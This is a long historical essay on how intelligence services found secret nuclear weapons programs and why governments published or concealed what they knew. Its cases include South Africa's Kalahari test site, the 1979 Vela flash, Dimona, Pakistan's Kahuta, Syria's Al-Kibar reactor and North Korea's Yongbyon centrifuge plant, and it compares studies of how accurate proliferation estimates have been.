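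In March 1993, after South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and had been working on a seventh when the government stopped the program and destroyed them. In *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, Richelson credits American intelligence with judging correctly in 1977 that South Africa's acquisition of nuclear weapons could be delayed but not prevented. De Klerk dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, so detection took about three years, one of the shortest lags in any of these cases. But it took almost sixteen more years for the public to learn for certain, from South Africa itself, what the country had built.

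### Why the rivals cooperated

The Kalahari site was unusually easy to expose. The shafts and tower were in empty desert, with no ordinary industry nearby that could explain them. Once the Soviet Union had named the area, the United States could photograph it without anyone's permission, so Carter did not have to trust Brezhnev. Moscow did not have to reveal much about its methods either, and its first message gave no source. Satellites could reveal far less about the enrichment plant and the workshops where South Africa later assembled its bombs.

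South Africa was also a convenient target. Apartheid had isolated it, and no major power would defend its right to a bomb. Its nuclear power program depended on Western suppliers, so the governments asking it for promises could withhold supplies.

Both Moscow and Washington could expect to gain from stopping the test. The Soviet Union could present itself to African governments as their protector and embarrass the Western countries that traded with Pretoria. Carter had made preventing the spread of nuclear weapons one of his main causes, and Farley warned in his memo that if the United States hesitated, other countries might take the matter to the Security Council. White House officials also told reporters that Brezhnev's private approach had helped improve US-Soviet relations, which had been poor because of Carter's criticism of how Moscow treated dissidents.

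None of this required either government to expose its own secrets or a close ally's. Two years later, a possible nuclear test raised the question of what Washington would do if a friendly country might be responsible.

### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light somewhere around the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern because the fireball flares, its shock wave briefly blocks the light, and the light returns as the air clears. Vela satellites had recorded dozens of double flashes before, all from nuclear tests.

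The satellite could not locate the flash precisely. American officials told an ally that the possible area covered the South Atlantic, Antarctica, southern Africa and part of the Indian Ocean, according to *Pages 40-41 from FCO 105259* (2023), a summary of the British file. Carter wrote in his diary that the flash was South Africa, Israel using a ship, or nothing.

Most government scientists at first thought the Vela satellite had detected a nuclear explosion. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) published the findings of a CIA panel of scientists, which concluded in October that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The prominent physicist Richard Garwin wrote that month that he would bet two to one on a nuclear explosion. But aircraft sampling the air found no fallout, and earthquake detectors recorded nothing useful. A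 report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was a false alarm. The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design life.

A clear finding would have been very awkward for Carter, who had negotiated a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt only six months earlier. Israel already had an undeclared nuclear weapons program, and if it had carried out the test, American law might have required sanctions against it. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide who believed that the flash was a test, recalls a senior State Department official telling him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept saying so.

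After the story leaked in late October, the White House appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the technical evidence. The panel concluded in 1980 that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear event". Its main reason was that the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed more during the second part of the flash than they should have if the light came from the distant Earth. The panel thought the flash was more likely sunlight reflecting off nearby debris, perhaps after a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite. Garwin, a panel member, signed the report, and nobody has established why he changed his mind.

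Many intelligence officials rejected the panel's conclusion. The US Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sound recordings from that day and traced a signal to the area around the Prince Edward Islands, which South Africa controls. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the signals were unique to nuclear explosions at sea and called the panel's report a "whitewash". Carter wrote in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. Stansfield Turner, then the CIA director, later said he had never taken the Ruina panel seriously.

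Later work has strengthened the case for a test. A Los Alamos scientist found that the satellite's sensors had probably worked properly. In 2018 the physicists Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, collected soon after the flash, was consistent with fallout from a small explosion in the southern Indian Ocean. Burr and Cohen also think the flash was probably a test, most likely by Israel and possibly with South African help. The evidence now suggests there was a test, but it is much weaker on who was responsible, and the laboratory's full report on the underwater sounds was still classified when Burr and Cohen wrote.

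American analysts reasoned at the time that South Africa could test a bomb quickly over a remote ocean without leaving clear evidence of its responsibility, according to a study released by the National Security Archive. A test at home would need a prepared site, which foreign services might find, as they had in the Kalahari. This time, neither the Americans nor the Soviets had a tower or shaft to photograph. American officials still planned to tell Moscow about the flash through the private channel they had used in 1977, and to ask what the Soviets knew, according to a planning paper the archive also released.

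## Programs that were found and kept quiet

Governments that discover a secret weapons program often have a reason not to announce it. The Soviet Union kept quiet about the American atomic bomb project because it wanted to copy it. The United States wanted to avoid a confrontation with Israel over its reactor in the 1960s. The flash of 1979, a suspected nuclear test, was awkward for Washington because the most likely source was a friendly country. In the 1980s, the United States needed Pakistan's help and had reason to keep quiet about its program. In 2007, Israel and the United States kept quiet about a Syrian reactor because they feared that publicity would start a war.

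### The Manhattan Project

During the Second World War the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs in a program called the Manhattan Project. The United States kept the work secret from its enemies and from the Soviet Union, its ally against Germany. Soviet intelligence learned in 1941 that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible, and it later gained sources inside the American project. When President Harry Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Joseph Stalin in July 1945, Stalin, who already knew about it, showed little interest.

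The two most important spies were physicists. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain. Ted Hall, an American who had graduated from Harvard at 18, offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to notes from the Soviet archives, he called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He wanted the Soviets to know about the bomb so that nobody could use it to blackmail them.

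*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of these spies, explains why the bomb design they passed on was so useful. The simplest bomb, the gun type that South Africa later built, needs uranium-235, but the Western Allies had tried to corner the world's best uranium ore, and separating enough uranium-235 from poor ore would have been slow and expensive. The Soviet Union could make plutonium from its ore more easily. Plutonium does not work in the simple design, so Soviet engineers needed an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. The mass needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of the density:

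critical mass ∝ 1 ÷ density²

Implosion compresses a bomb's plutonium, and doubling the density cuts the required mass to a quarter. Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the American implosion design. Having two copies reassured Soviet officials, who had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed, that the FBI had not planted a false design. They copied the American design for that test, in August 1949.

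The Soviet Union would have got the bomb without spies. The historian David Holloway judged that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952, which suggests that spying saved two or three years. The spies' contribution is hard to separate from that of the Smyth Report, an official American account of the bomb project published in August 1945. Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide and filled some of its gaps with stolen documents.

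The Manhattan Project's security staff missed the main spies. They investigated more than 1,500 leaks of secret information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most involved careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Chicago Bible college. Only about 100 cases involved suspected espionage. After the war, American codebreakers used Soviet cables to identify Fuchs and Hall as spies.

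Moscow had little to gain from exposing the Manhattan Project. An announcement would have alerted Germany and revealed to Washington that there were spies in its laboratories. No treaty banned atomic bombs, so Moscow had no violation to denounce. Stalin also wanted the bomb for himself, and a rival that wants the same weapon will value a secret more if others do not know it.

### The discovery of Dimona

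Israel's leaders began working towards a nuclear weapons option in 1955. In October 1957 France secretly agreed to supply a large reactor suited to making plutonium, and construction began near the town of Dimona in early 1958. Israel hid the project above all from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and could have pressed France to withdraw.

The first known tip reached American diplomats by chance in late July 1960. An employee of the company that had supplied Israel with a small research reactor at Soreq told them that the French were helping to build a much bigger one. He had heard about it from an Israeli oil executive. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) also describes how an American party flew near the site by helicopter that September and asked about the construction. Their Israeli host improvised and called it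 a textile plant.

In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, visited Israel as a guest of its atomic energy commission. His hosts were guarded, but one person let slip that a laboratory expected to handle gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg reported his suspicions to American officials. On 8 December the US intelligence agencies concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose". They reached this conclusion more than five years after Israel committed to the program and at least two years after construction began.

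A January 1961 review found that American agencies had useful clues as early as April 1958. That month the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an experimental reactor, and American analysts assumed he meant Soreq. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, but the memo about this did not get past the middle ranks of two agencies until December 1960. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, analysts also dismissed a 1959 report about the desert site because other claims in it were false. Britain had shipped the heavy water and apparently did not tell Washington.

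Cohen and Burr think that Israel's nuclear project might not have survived if Washington had found it a year or two earlier and pressured France and Norway. This is plausible because President Charles de Gaulle had his own doubts and tried to end official French involvement in 1960. Other services did no better than the Americans. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that West German intelligence was still saying in 1985 that it had no proof of an Israeli bomb.

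The reactor became public knowledge within days of the American finding. Newspapers ran stories based partly on leaks from John McCone, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who then said on television that Israel had not told Washington about it. On 21 December 1960 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that Dimona was for peaceful research. The State Department publicly welcomed his assurance, but ten days later it privately told its embassy that his explanations "appear evasive". So the public learned that the reactor existed but not that American intelligence thought it was for weapons.

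President Dwight Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and did not want a crisis with a friendly country that had strong support in the United States. His officials chose to press quietly for inspections.

### Inspections and the agreement of 1969

President John F. Kennedy pushed much harder. In 1963 he warned Israel's leaders that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona, according to letters published by the National Security Archive. American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969.

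*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes how staff at Israel's Dimona reactor hid the weapons work from visiting Americans. To get plutonium for a bomb, Israel had to separate it chemically from the reactor's used fuel, and it had built a six-storey underground plant to do this. Staff spent weeks before each visit disguising parts of the site. They told the Americans that Dimona trained scientists and that the used fuel would probably go back to France, but they were processing it themselves every six months.

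In 1966 the visiting scientists acknowledged a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since their last visit, and they recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant. Early in 1967 Israeli sources told the US embassy that Israel had finished, or nearly finished, a plutonium separation plant at Dimona and could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. But after their visit that April, the scientists reported flatly that no such plant existed or was being built. Weeks later, just before the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

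*1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a December 1960 American intelligence report that correctly said the project would include a separation plant. Later assessments still treated the question as open until the late 1960s. The inspections may have made matters worse by giving officials reassurance from people who had visited the site.

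By 1969 senior American officials believed that Israel had a bomb or could soon assemble one. Many of them, including Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, wanted President Richard Nixon to try to stop it. Nixon refused to pressure Israel by holding back the Phantom fighter jets it was buying. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir on 26 September, and nobody has produced a written record of what they agreed. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test or declare a bomb and that Nixon stopped pressing her. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling the lower-ranking officials who were still trying to arrange the next one.

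Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had set out the reasoning that July. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson quote his view in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He expected a publicly known Israeli bomb to push Arab states to seek nuclear protection from Moscow or nuclear weapons of their own. Since Washington could not make Israel give up the bomb, he thought the United States should at least persuade Israel to keep it secret.

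Israel's nuclear weapons program was never completely secret. In July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. In 1975 the State Department still refused to tell Congress that it was certain, because a leaked official statement would carry more weight than a newspaper's anonymous sources. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

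### Certifying Pakistan

The American government had more warning about Pakistan. In 1979 it discovered that Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, and President Carter cut off aid, as US law required. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States began sending weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and in 1981 Congress and the new president, Ronald Reagan, waived the law so that aid could resume.

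American intelligence kept a close watch on the bomb program, and in 1982 it found that Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for nuclear explosives. That July Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Zia first admitted that the information "must be true" and then denied everything. Walters thought that Zia was either badly informed or the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had met. By December Secretary of State George Shultz was telling Reagan that there was overwhelming evidence that Zia was breaking his promises.

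In 1985 some senators wanted to allow aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it did not have a nuclear weapon and was not developing one. Reagan could not honestly have certified that. His supporters passed a weaker version, the Pressler amendment, which required him to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that aid would make Pakistan less likely to acquire one. Under that wording, a country that had made most of the parts but had not assembled them could still qualify.

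Reagan certified Pakistan for continued aid in October 1986. The next week a newspaper article, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, said that intelligence reports described dramatic recent progress towards a weapon. The program was hardly a secret by then, but the administration would not officially draw the conclusion that would have ended Pakistan's aid.

In July 1987 US customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national, for trying to buy beryllium for nuclear weapons and a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. A separate law required the United States to cut off aid to any government that smuggled such goods out of the country. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, wanted Reagan to apply it. The State Department objected that this would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow about Afghanistan. In August an American diplomat told Zia that Kahuta had enriched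 uranium beyond 90 percent, although Zia had promised to stop at 5 percent. Zia laughed off the charge, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). A court convicted Pervez later that year, and Reagan certified Pakistan again.

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device, and the United States withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered, as Senator Larry Pressler recalled in the Congressional Record (1995). The timing suggests that the war had delayed this decision, and internal documents from the 1980s support this. But Pakistan's program had also advanced by 1990, so even a president who still needed Pakistan's help would have found it harder to sign the certification.

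The United States acted on what it knew, mostly in private. It persuaded other supplier countries to block exports to Pakistan, and its officials believed this delayed the program. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998.

Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, describes a review of eight cases, including Israel and Pakistan, by more than 50 officials and scholars. They found that when Washington failed to act effectively, it was usually because officials had other priorities or saw no good options, and rarely because they lacked timely intelligence. The White House did move quickly against the South Korean and Taiwanese programs in the 1970s, when Congress was paying attention and both governments depended on American support. The review probably understates how often intelligence fails, because it did not include Iraq, where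 the agencies missed most of the program.

### The Syrian reactor

Syria started building its reactor near Al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, around 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by 2006 but could not tell what it was. In March 2007 Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, reportedly copied photographs from a device belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. The pictures revealed the building as a reactor, about six years after construction began, because the inside closely resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

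Prime Minister Ehud Olmert shared the evidence with President George W. Bush and asked him to bomb the site. The CIA was confident that it was a reactor but much less sure that it belonged to a weapons program, because nobody had found a plant for separating the plutonium. Four years after the invasion of Iraq, Bush was unwilling to attack on that basis. According to his memoirs, he proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it, backed by the threat of force. Olmert refused. Syria could have dragged out the talks until the reactor was running, and bombing it then might have spread radioactive material.

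Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of 5 September 2007. Israel and the few American officials who knew the details said nothing about the target. They reasoned that President Bashar al-Assad could ignore the attack as long as nobody humiliated him in public, but might feel forced to retaliate if the world learned what he had lost. Assad said that Israel had hit an unused military building, and Syria did not strike back.

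The United States published its evidence on 24 April 2008, more than seven months later. Officials briefed Congress and released a video with photographs from inside the reactor. They said the danger of Syrian retaliation had fallen and that they wanted to pressure Iran and North Korea, which was then negotiating over its own nuclear program.

The delay probably helped keep the peace, although Syria was much weaker than Israel and might not have retaliated anyway. It also made the inspectors' work harder. By the time they reached the site in June 2008, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. They still found particles of man-made uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. Syria refused further visits to the site, and the IAEA did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month, the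 IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. In September 2025, the agency reported that samples from another Syrian site, thought to be connected to the reactor, also contained processed uranium. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018.

### Protecting the source

A government that wants to expose a violation may hesitate because the evidence could reveal how it was obtained. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that this fear often deters states from sharing what they know about other countries' violations. The British officer who questioned Fuchs in 1949 told him that the service was certain he had spied for Moscow, but did not reveal that the evidence came from decoded Soviet cables. The same cables identified Hall, but the US government never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read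 them.

An international body can ease the problem if it can keep a secret. The IAEA can follow up a government's private tip with its own inspection, without revealing who provided the tip. But governments then have to trust the agency's staff, who come from many countries, including some that their own intelligence services spy on.

Carnegie and Carson tested the idea with new data on intelligence disclosures and a review of all known attempts to get nuclear weapons. According to a summary of their article, member states shared more intelligence once the IAEA became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities in the world fell. The decline is harder to interpret because the agency was also gaining stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, and the end of the Cold War had removed some countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

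Governments that share intelligence with inspectors gain some influence over what the inspectors investigate. A forged or one-sided tip can damage an agency's reputation, as the Niger documents might have done if the IAEA had accepted them as genuine. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but considers it critical to checking arms control agreements.

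Better protection for sources would probably have made little difference to whether Washington exposed the Dimona and Pakistani programs. It already had enough evidence to confront both governments in private, and kept quiet in public to preserve its relationships with them. Diplomacy also explains most of the secrecy around the 1990 protests to Moscow over biological weapons. The three governments kept quiet about Fordow because they were waiting for stronger evidence.

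### When publicity weakens a rule

In an earlier article, Carnegie and Carson argue for secrecy on the less obvious ground that exposing violations can weaken a rule by showing that it is widely broken. A government that had thought nuclear weapons were taboo may learn that several others are building them and expect less disgrace if it does the same. Learning of a violation nearby can also frighten it into arming itself. Sociologists have found that people similarly become more willing to evade taxes once they learn how many others do.

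The two authors built a formal model in which a powerful state, the enforcer, discovers that another state is secretly breaking a rule and must decide whether to tell a third state. In a simplified version, the enforcer gains *v* for every state that keeps the rule and loses a small amount *c* by hiding a violation. The third state obeys the rule as long as it does not know about the violation.

| If the enforcer publishes | Its payoff from publishing | Its payoff from hiding |
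|---|---|---|
| The violator stops | 2*v* | *v* − *c* |
| The violator continues, and the third state still obeys | *v* | *v* − *c* |
| The violator continues, and the third state copies it | 0 | *v* − *c* |

Hiding is the better choice only in the last row, as long as *v* is larger than *c*. The model therefore predicts that the United States will keep quiet when it cannot stop a program and expects others to copy it.

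Carnegie and Carson checked this against 13 nuclear programs and found that it fitted all of them. By their count, Washington concealed five (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and pre-1990 Iraq) and publicised the other eight. South Korea, for example, depended heavily on American trade and protection. In the mid-1970s US officials leaked its plans to the press and warned its suppliers, and in 1976 South Korea suspended its formal weapons program. Brazil was unlikely to give in to pressure, but Washington did not expect Brazil's neighbours to race to build a bomb, so it had little reason to hide the program.

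The internal records support the theory best for Israel. Kissinger and other officials wrote about almost exactly these dangers, and some worried about countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden. A 1975 CIA study also recommended delaying the public emergence of new nuclear powers to slow proliferation.

The paper's perfect score across 13 cases is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on some difficult judgements. The paper counts a private warning to another government as publicity, so some of its "publicised" programs were never exposed in a way that outsiders could check. It classes South Africa as a case of concealment, although Carter shared the finding with allies in 1977 and discussed the test site at a press conference. It also acknowledges that Pakistan had more than one sufficient explanation. The paper rejects the simpler theory that Washington just protects its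 friends, because India and Iraq were not allies, but friendship, or at least a shared enemy, explains Israel and Pakistan quite well. It excludes Syria because the United States did not know more than other states did.

Hiding violations also does long-term harm in Carnegie and Carson's model. Once other governments know that the enforcer sometimes keeps quiet, they can no longer take reassurance from its silence, and a nervous state may arm itself against a program that does not exist. Carnegie and Carson suggest that countries strengthened the IAEA after 1991 partly because they had learned that Washington had hidden what it knew about Iraq. The surprise discovery of the calutrons was probably a bigger reason, since Washington had failed to recognise that program and so could not have concealed it.

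## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

Eleven cases, one of them a false alarm, compare as follows.

| Hidden program or site | Detection lag | Decisive source | Who published | Did others believe it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 15½ years | Defector | United States in part, from 1980; Russia in 1992 | Some scientists doubted it until the 1990s | Private protests won visits; the program shrank after the Soviet collapse |
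| Iraq's calutrons | About 9 years | Engineer who fled, then inspectors | Inspectors, 1991 | Yes | Inspectors dismantled the program |
| Iraq's supposed weapons, 2003 | False alarm | Lying informant and misread purchases | United States and Britain | Many did; inspectors grew doubtful | Invasion |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2 years (17 for the whole enrichment program) | Exile group, perhaps with a government's help | Exile group, 2002 | Yes, after satellite images and inspections | Iran suspended enrichment until 2006 |
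| Fordow, Iran | About 3 years | Several, reportedly including a British spy | United States, Britain and France, 2009 | Yes | Sanctions and inspections, but Iran finished the plant |
| South Africa's test site | About 3 years from the decision to build a bomb | Soviet, then American satellites | Soviet Union, then United States, 1977 | Yes, among the main governments | No test there, but six bombs |
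| Dimona, Israel | Over 5 years | Chance remarks by people with access | American leaks, 1960 | The reactor, yes; its purpose stayed unofficial | Visits failed to stop the bomb |
| Kahuta, Pakistan | Unclear; found in 1979 | Mixed, including purchases abroad | Mostly the press | Yes, though Washington avoided saying so | Delays, then open tests in 1998 |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | About 6 years | Photographs copied from an official's device | United States, 2008 | Mostly; the IAEA agreed in 2011 | Israel had already bombed it |
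| Manhattan Project | Short; first reports in 1941 | Spies inside | No rival | Not applicable | The Soviet Union copied the bomb |
| North Korea's centrifuge plant | About 1½ years | North Korea itself | A visiting American scientist, 2010 | Yes | The plant was already complete |

The median lag is about four years, excluding Pakistan, the Manhattan Project and the false alarm. That figure is rough because some of the lags are for single buildings and others are for whole programs. Counting Iran's enrichment program from its start in 1985, instead of from the first digging at Natanz, raises the median to five and a half years.

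### Which sources worked where

Insiders mattered most where the activity was dual-use, as in the Soviet germ factories, because analysts needed someone who knew what the work was for. At Al-Kibar, stolen photographs of the interior provided that information. Satellites were most useful at the Kalahari site because it could hardly have been anything but a test site.

Even there, the Americans needed a tip, as they did again with Sverdlovsk. Private researchers studied Natanz only after the exiles had named it. In these cases, an earlier hint about where to point the cameras would have helped more than additional cameras.

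Inspectors were best at testing a claim that someone else had made, as at Natanz and in Iraq in early 2003. But their value depended on the terms of the visit, which were far better in Iraq after 1991 than at Dimona.

Access also mattered in an older pair of cases. The historian Vince Houghton argued that American intelligence judged Nazi Germany's bomb program correctly because one general ran the whole intelligence effort, and then failed against the Soviet Union because the work was scattered among agencies. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, who reviewed his book in *Book Review Roundtable*, were not persuaded. They point out that the Americans became confident about Germany only after invading armies let them question its scientists and enter its laboratories. Nobody could do that in the Soviet Union. On 1 July 1949 the CIA estimated that Moscow could not build a bomb before mid-1951,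 but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The cases differ most in what happened after the discovery, and the quality of the intelligence explains little of that difference. South Africa depended on Western nuclear suppliers and gave up its test within weeks. Iran had fewer such ties by 2009 and finished Fordow after it had been exposed. Iraq lost its program because it had been defeated in a war.

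### How often analysts are right

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often intelligence fails, since official inquiries and historians mostly study disasters. Counting all the judgements would be fairer, but it is hard. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* tried to work out a "batting average" for nearly twenty years of American estimates and gave up, as there were at least 1,200 papers containing perhaps 25,000 separate judgements.

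Later researchers measured the accuracy of intelligence assessments by narrowing the question. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Nicholas Miller scored close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to get nuclear weapons. He counted an assessment as right if analysts had put the odds above 50 percent and the event happened in the period they named, or below 50 percent and it didn't. Close to 80 percent were right.

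The analysts improved abruptly. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives a success rate of 39 percent for 1957, 56 percent for 1958 and 92 percent for 1960. Most of the early errors were predictions of bombs that never came. In 1957 and 1958 the analysts treated 14 outcomes as certain, and six of them happened. From 1960 to 1966 they treated 31 outcomes as certain and were right about 29.

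The analysts' success rate means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting restraint. By the appendix's counts, that rule would have been right about 58 percent of the time in 1957 and 1958, better than the analysts' 49 percent. Between 1960 and 1966 it would have been right 64 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent for the analysts, whose predictions by then clearly reflected some real knowledge.

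Miller concludes that US intelligence assessments improved because the agencies had learned from their early failures. Vaguer wording does not seem to explain the improvement. He had to leave out about a fifth of the assessments for using words like "might" or "could", but such wording was no more common in the 1960s than before. New technology does not explain it well either. The United States began launching Corona spy satellites in 1959 but did not aim them at Japan and the European allies, where the assessments improved.

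That last detail limits how far his results apply to secret programs. Much of the improvement came because analysts stopped expecting countries such as Canada, Sweden and West Germany to build bombs. Israel was hiding a real weapons program and was a target of the new satellites, yet assessments of Israel became less accurate after 1958.

Alex Bollfrass, then a Harvard researcher, compared several countries' intelligence services during the Cold War. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website, he reported that American and British estimates of nuclear programs were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European services got about half of theirs wrong. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, which makes the 2003 overestimate of Iraq a rare exception.

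He also found that services did worse against large, complicated programs and better where the IAEA had stricter inspection rights, which fits the historical cases well. More surprisingly, he found that estimates were usually less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports. Procurement records gave investigators useful leads in Syria and elsewhere, but such records evidently aren't enough to produce an accurate estimate. British and American intelligence were watching A. Q. Khan while he was still buying parts for Pakistan, yet they underestimated Pakistan's progress.

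### Why other researchers find overprediction

Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, found a decades-old pattern of the United States overestimating nuclear threats. A common explanation is that analysts can see a country's reactors and laboratories more easily than its leaders' plans, so they go from judging that it could build a bomb to predicting that it will.

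Miller's false alarms and Bollfrass's underestimates conflict less than they seem to, because the two bodies of work partly measure different things. Forecasts of which countries will seek the bomb over the next ten years offer many chances for false alarms, because most countries never do. Estimates of how far an existing secret program has got are more likely to be too low, since the government is hiding its progress. Miller's false alarms also cluster in 1957 and 1958, before the period in which Bollfrass found underestimates so dominant.

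The consequences of each mistake also influence which one people make. Joshua Rovner, a reviewer in the roundtable on Houghton's book, notes that overestimating Hitler's bomb program did the Allies little harm, while missing a real one could have been catastrophic. By contrast, the overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs helped start a war in 2003.

Individual officials seem to lean towards false alarms. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Formal estimates go through several rounds of review before they reach a president, which may filter out some of these errors, though the 2002 Iraq estimate was a false alarm despite being reviewed.

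### Judging intentions and finding sites

A service can judge a country's intentions correctly and still miss its secret plant. The best example is Argentina, which Bollfrass (2021) examined alongside India in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*. In 1978 Argentina began building a uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. British analysts wrote in 1979 and 1980 that they saw no current weapons program. As far as historians can tell, they were right, but they did not know the plant existed. West German intelligence did not report it either, although German companies worked closely with Argentina's nuclear industry.

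The world learned about the plant in November 1983, when Argentina's president announced it. The CIA wrote two years later that it had known since 1981, but its earlier assessments had not mentioned the plant. A former Argentine official said that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and that his hosts had camouflaged everything and given him a false tour. If that is true, the Americans detected the site but failed to recognise what it was, which could explain the omission.

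India, by contrast, did not hide its facilities, and Bollfrass found that intelligence services usually described its current capabilities accurately. In 1969, British intelligence promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, though it acknowledged that India could prepare a mere demonstration quickly and in secret. India exploded its first device in May 1974, and neither Britain nor the United States gave any warning. An American post-mortem found that the few useful reports had received little attention, and that intelligence collectors had assumed someone else was responsible for getting hard evidence.

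A high score for predicting intentions is weak evidence about the chance of finding a hidden building. In Bollfrass's two cases, analysts who knew more about a country's nuclear equipment described it better, but extra reporting on what its leaders wanted often did not help analysts understand their intentions.

### The missed plant at Yongbyon

The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, was much more pessimistic than the academics. Its *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) listed what the United States would need to monitor in future, including very small weapons programs, undeclared sites and unfamiliar production methods. The board judged that the available solutions were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist".

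The board was considering harder future targets, so its verdict does not directly conflict with a good record against the larger programs of the Cold War. It was also arguing for new surveillance programs, which gave it a reason to stress the gaps. It wanted agencies to rely less on periodic checks of known sites and to follow people, money and trade continuously. The Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* quotes the former CIA analyst Bruce Riedel on the recent record: "we found these at the last moment, if we found them at all." The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) reports that the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons had taken significant steps to maintain its monitoring skills.

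One of the cases behind Riedel's remark was a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre and one of the most closely watched places in the world. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, went there in November 2010 expecting at most a few small groups of centrifuges. His hosts took him to an observation deck above two long halls and told him that 2,000 centrifuges were already running there (Hecker 2010, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*).

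Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was an idle workshop for reactor fuel. North Korea expelled inspectors in the spring of 2009 and, by its account, started converting the building for centrifuges that April. Satellites could see the building the whole time, but the centrifuges were inside, and analysts thought they already understood what the building was. Satellites did detect a new reactor under construction nearby, because it required a large pit in the open.

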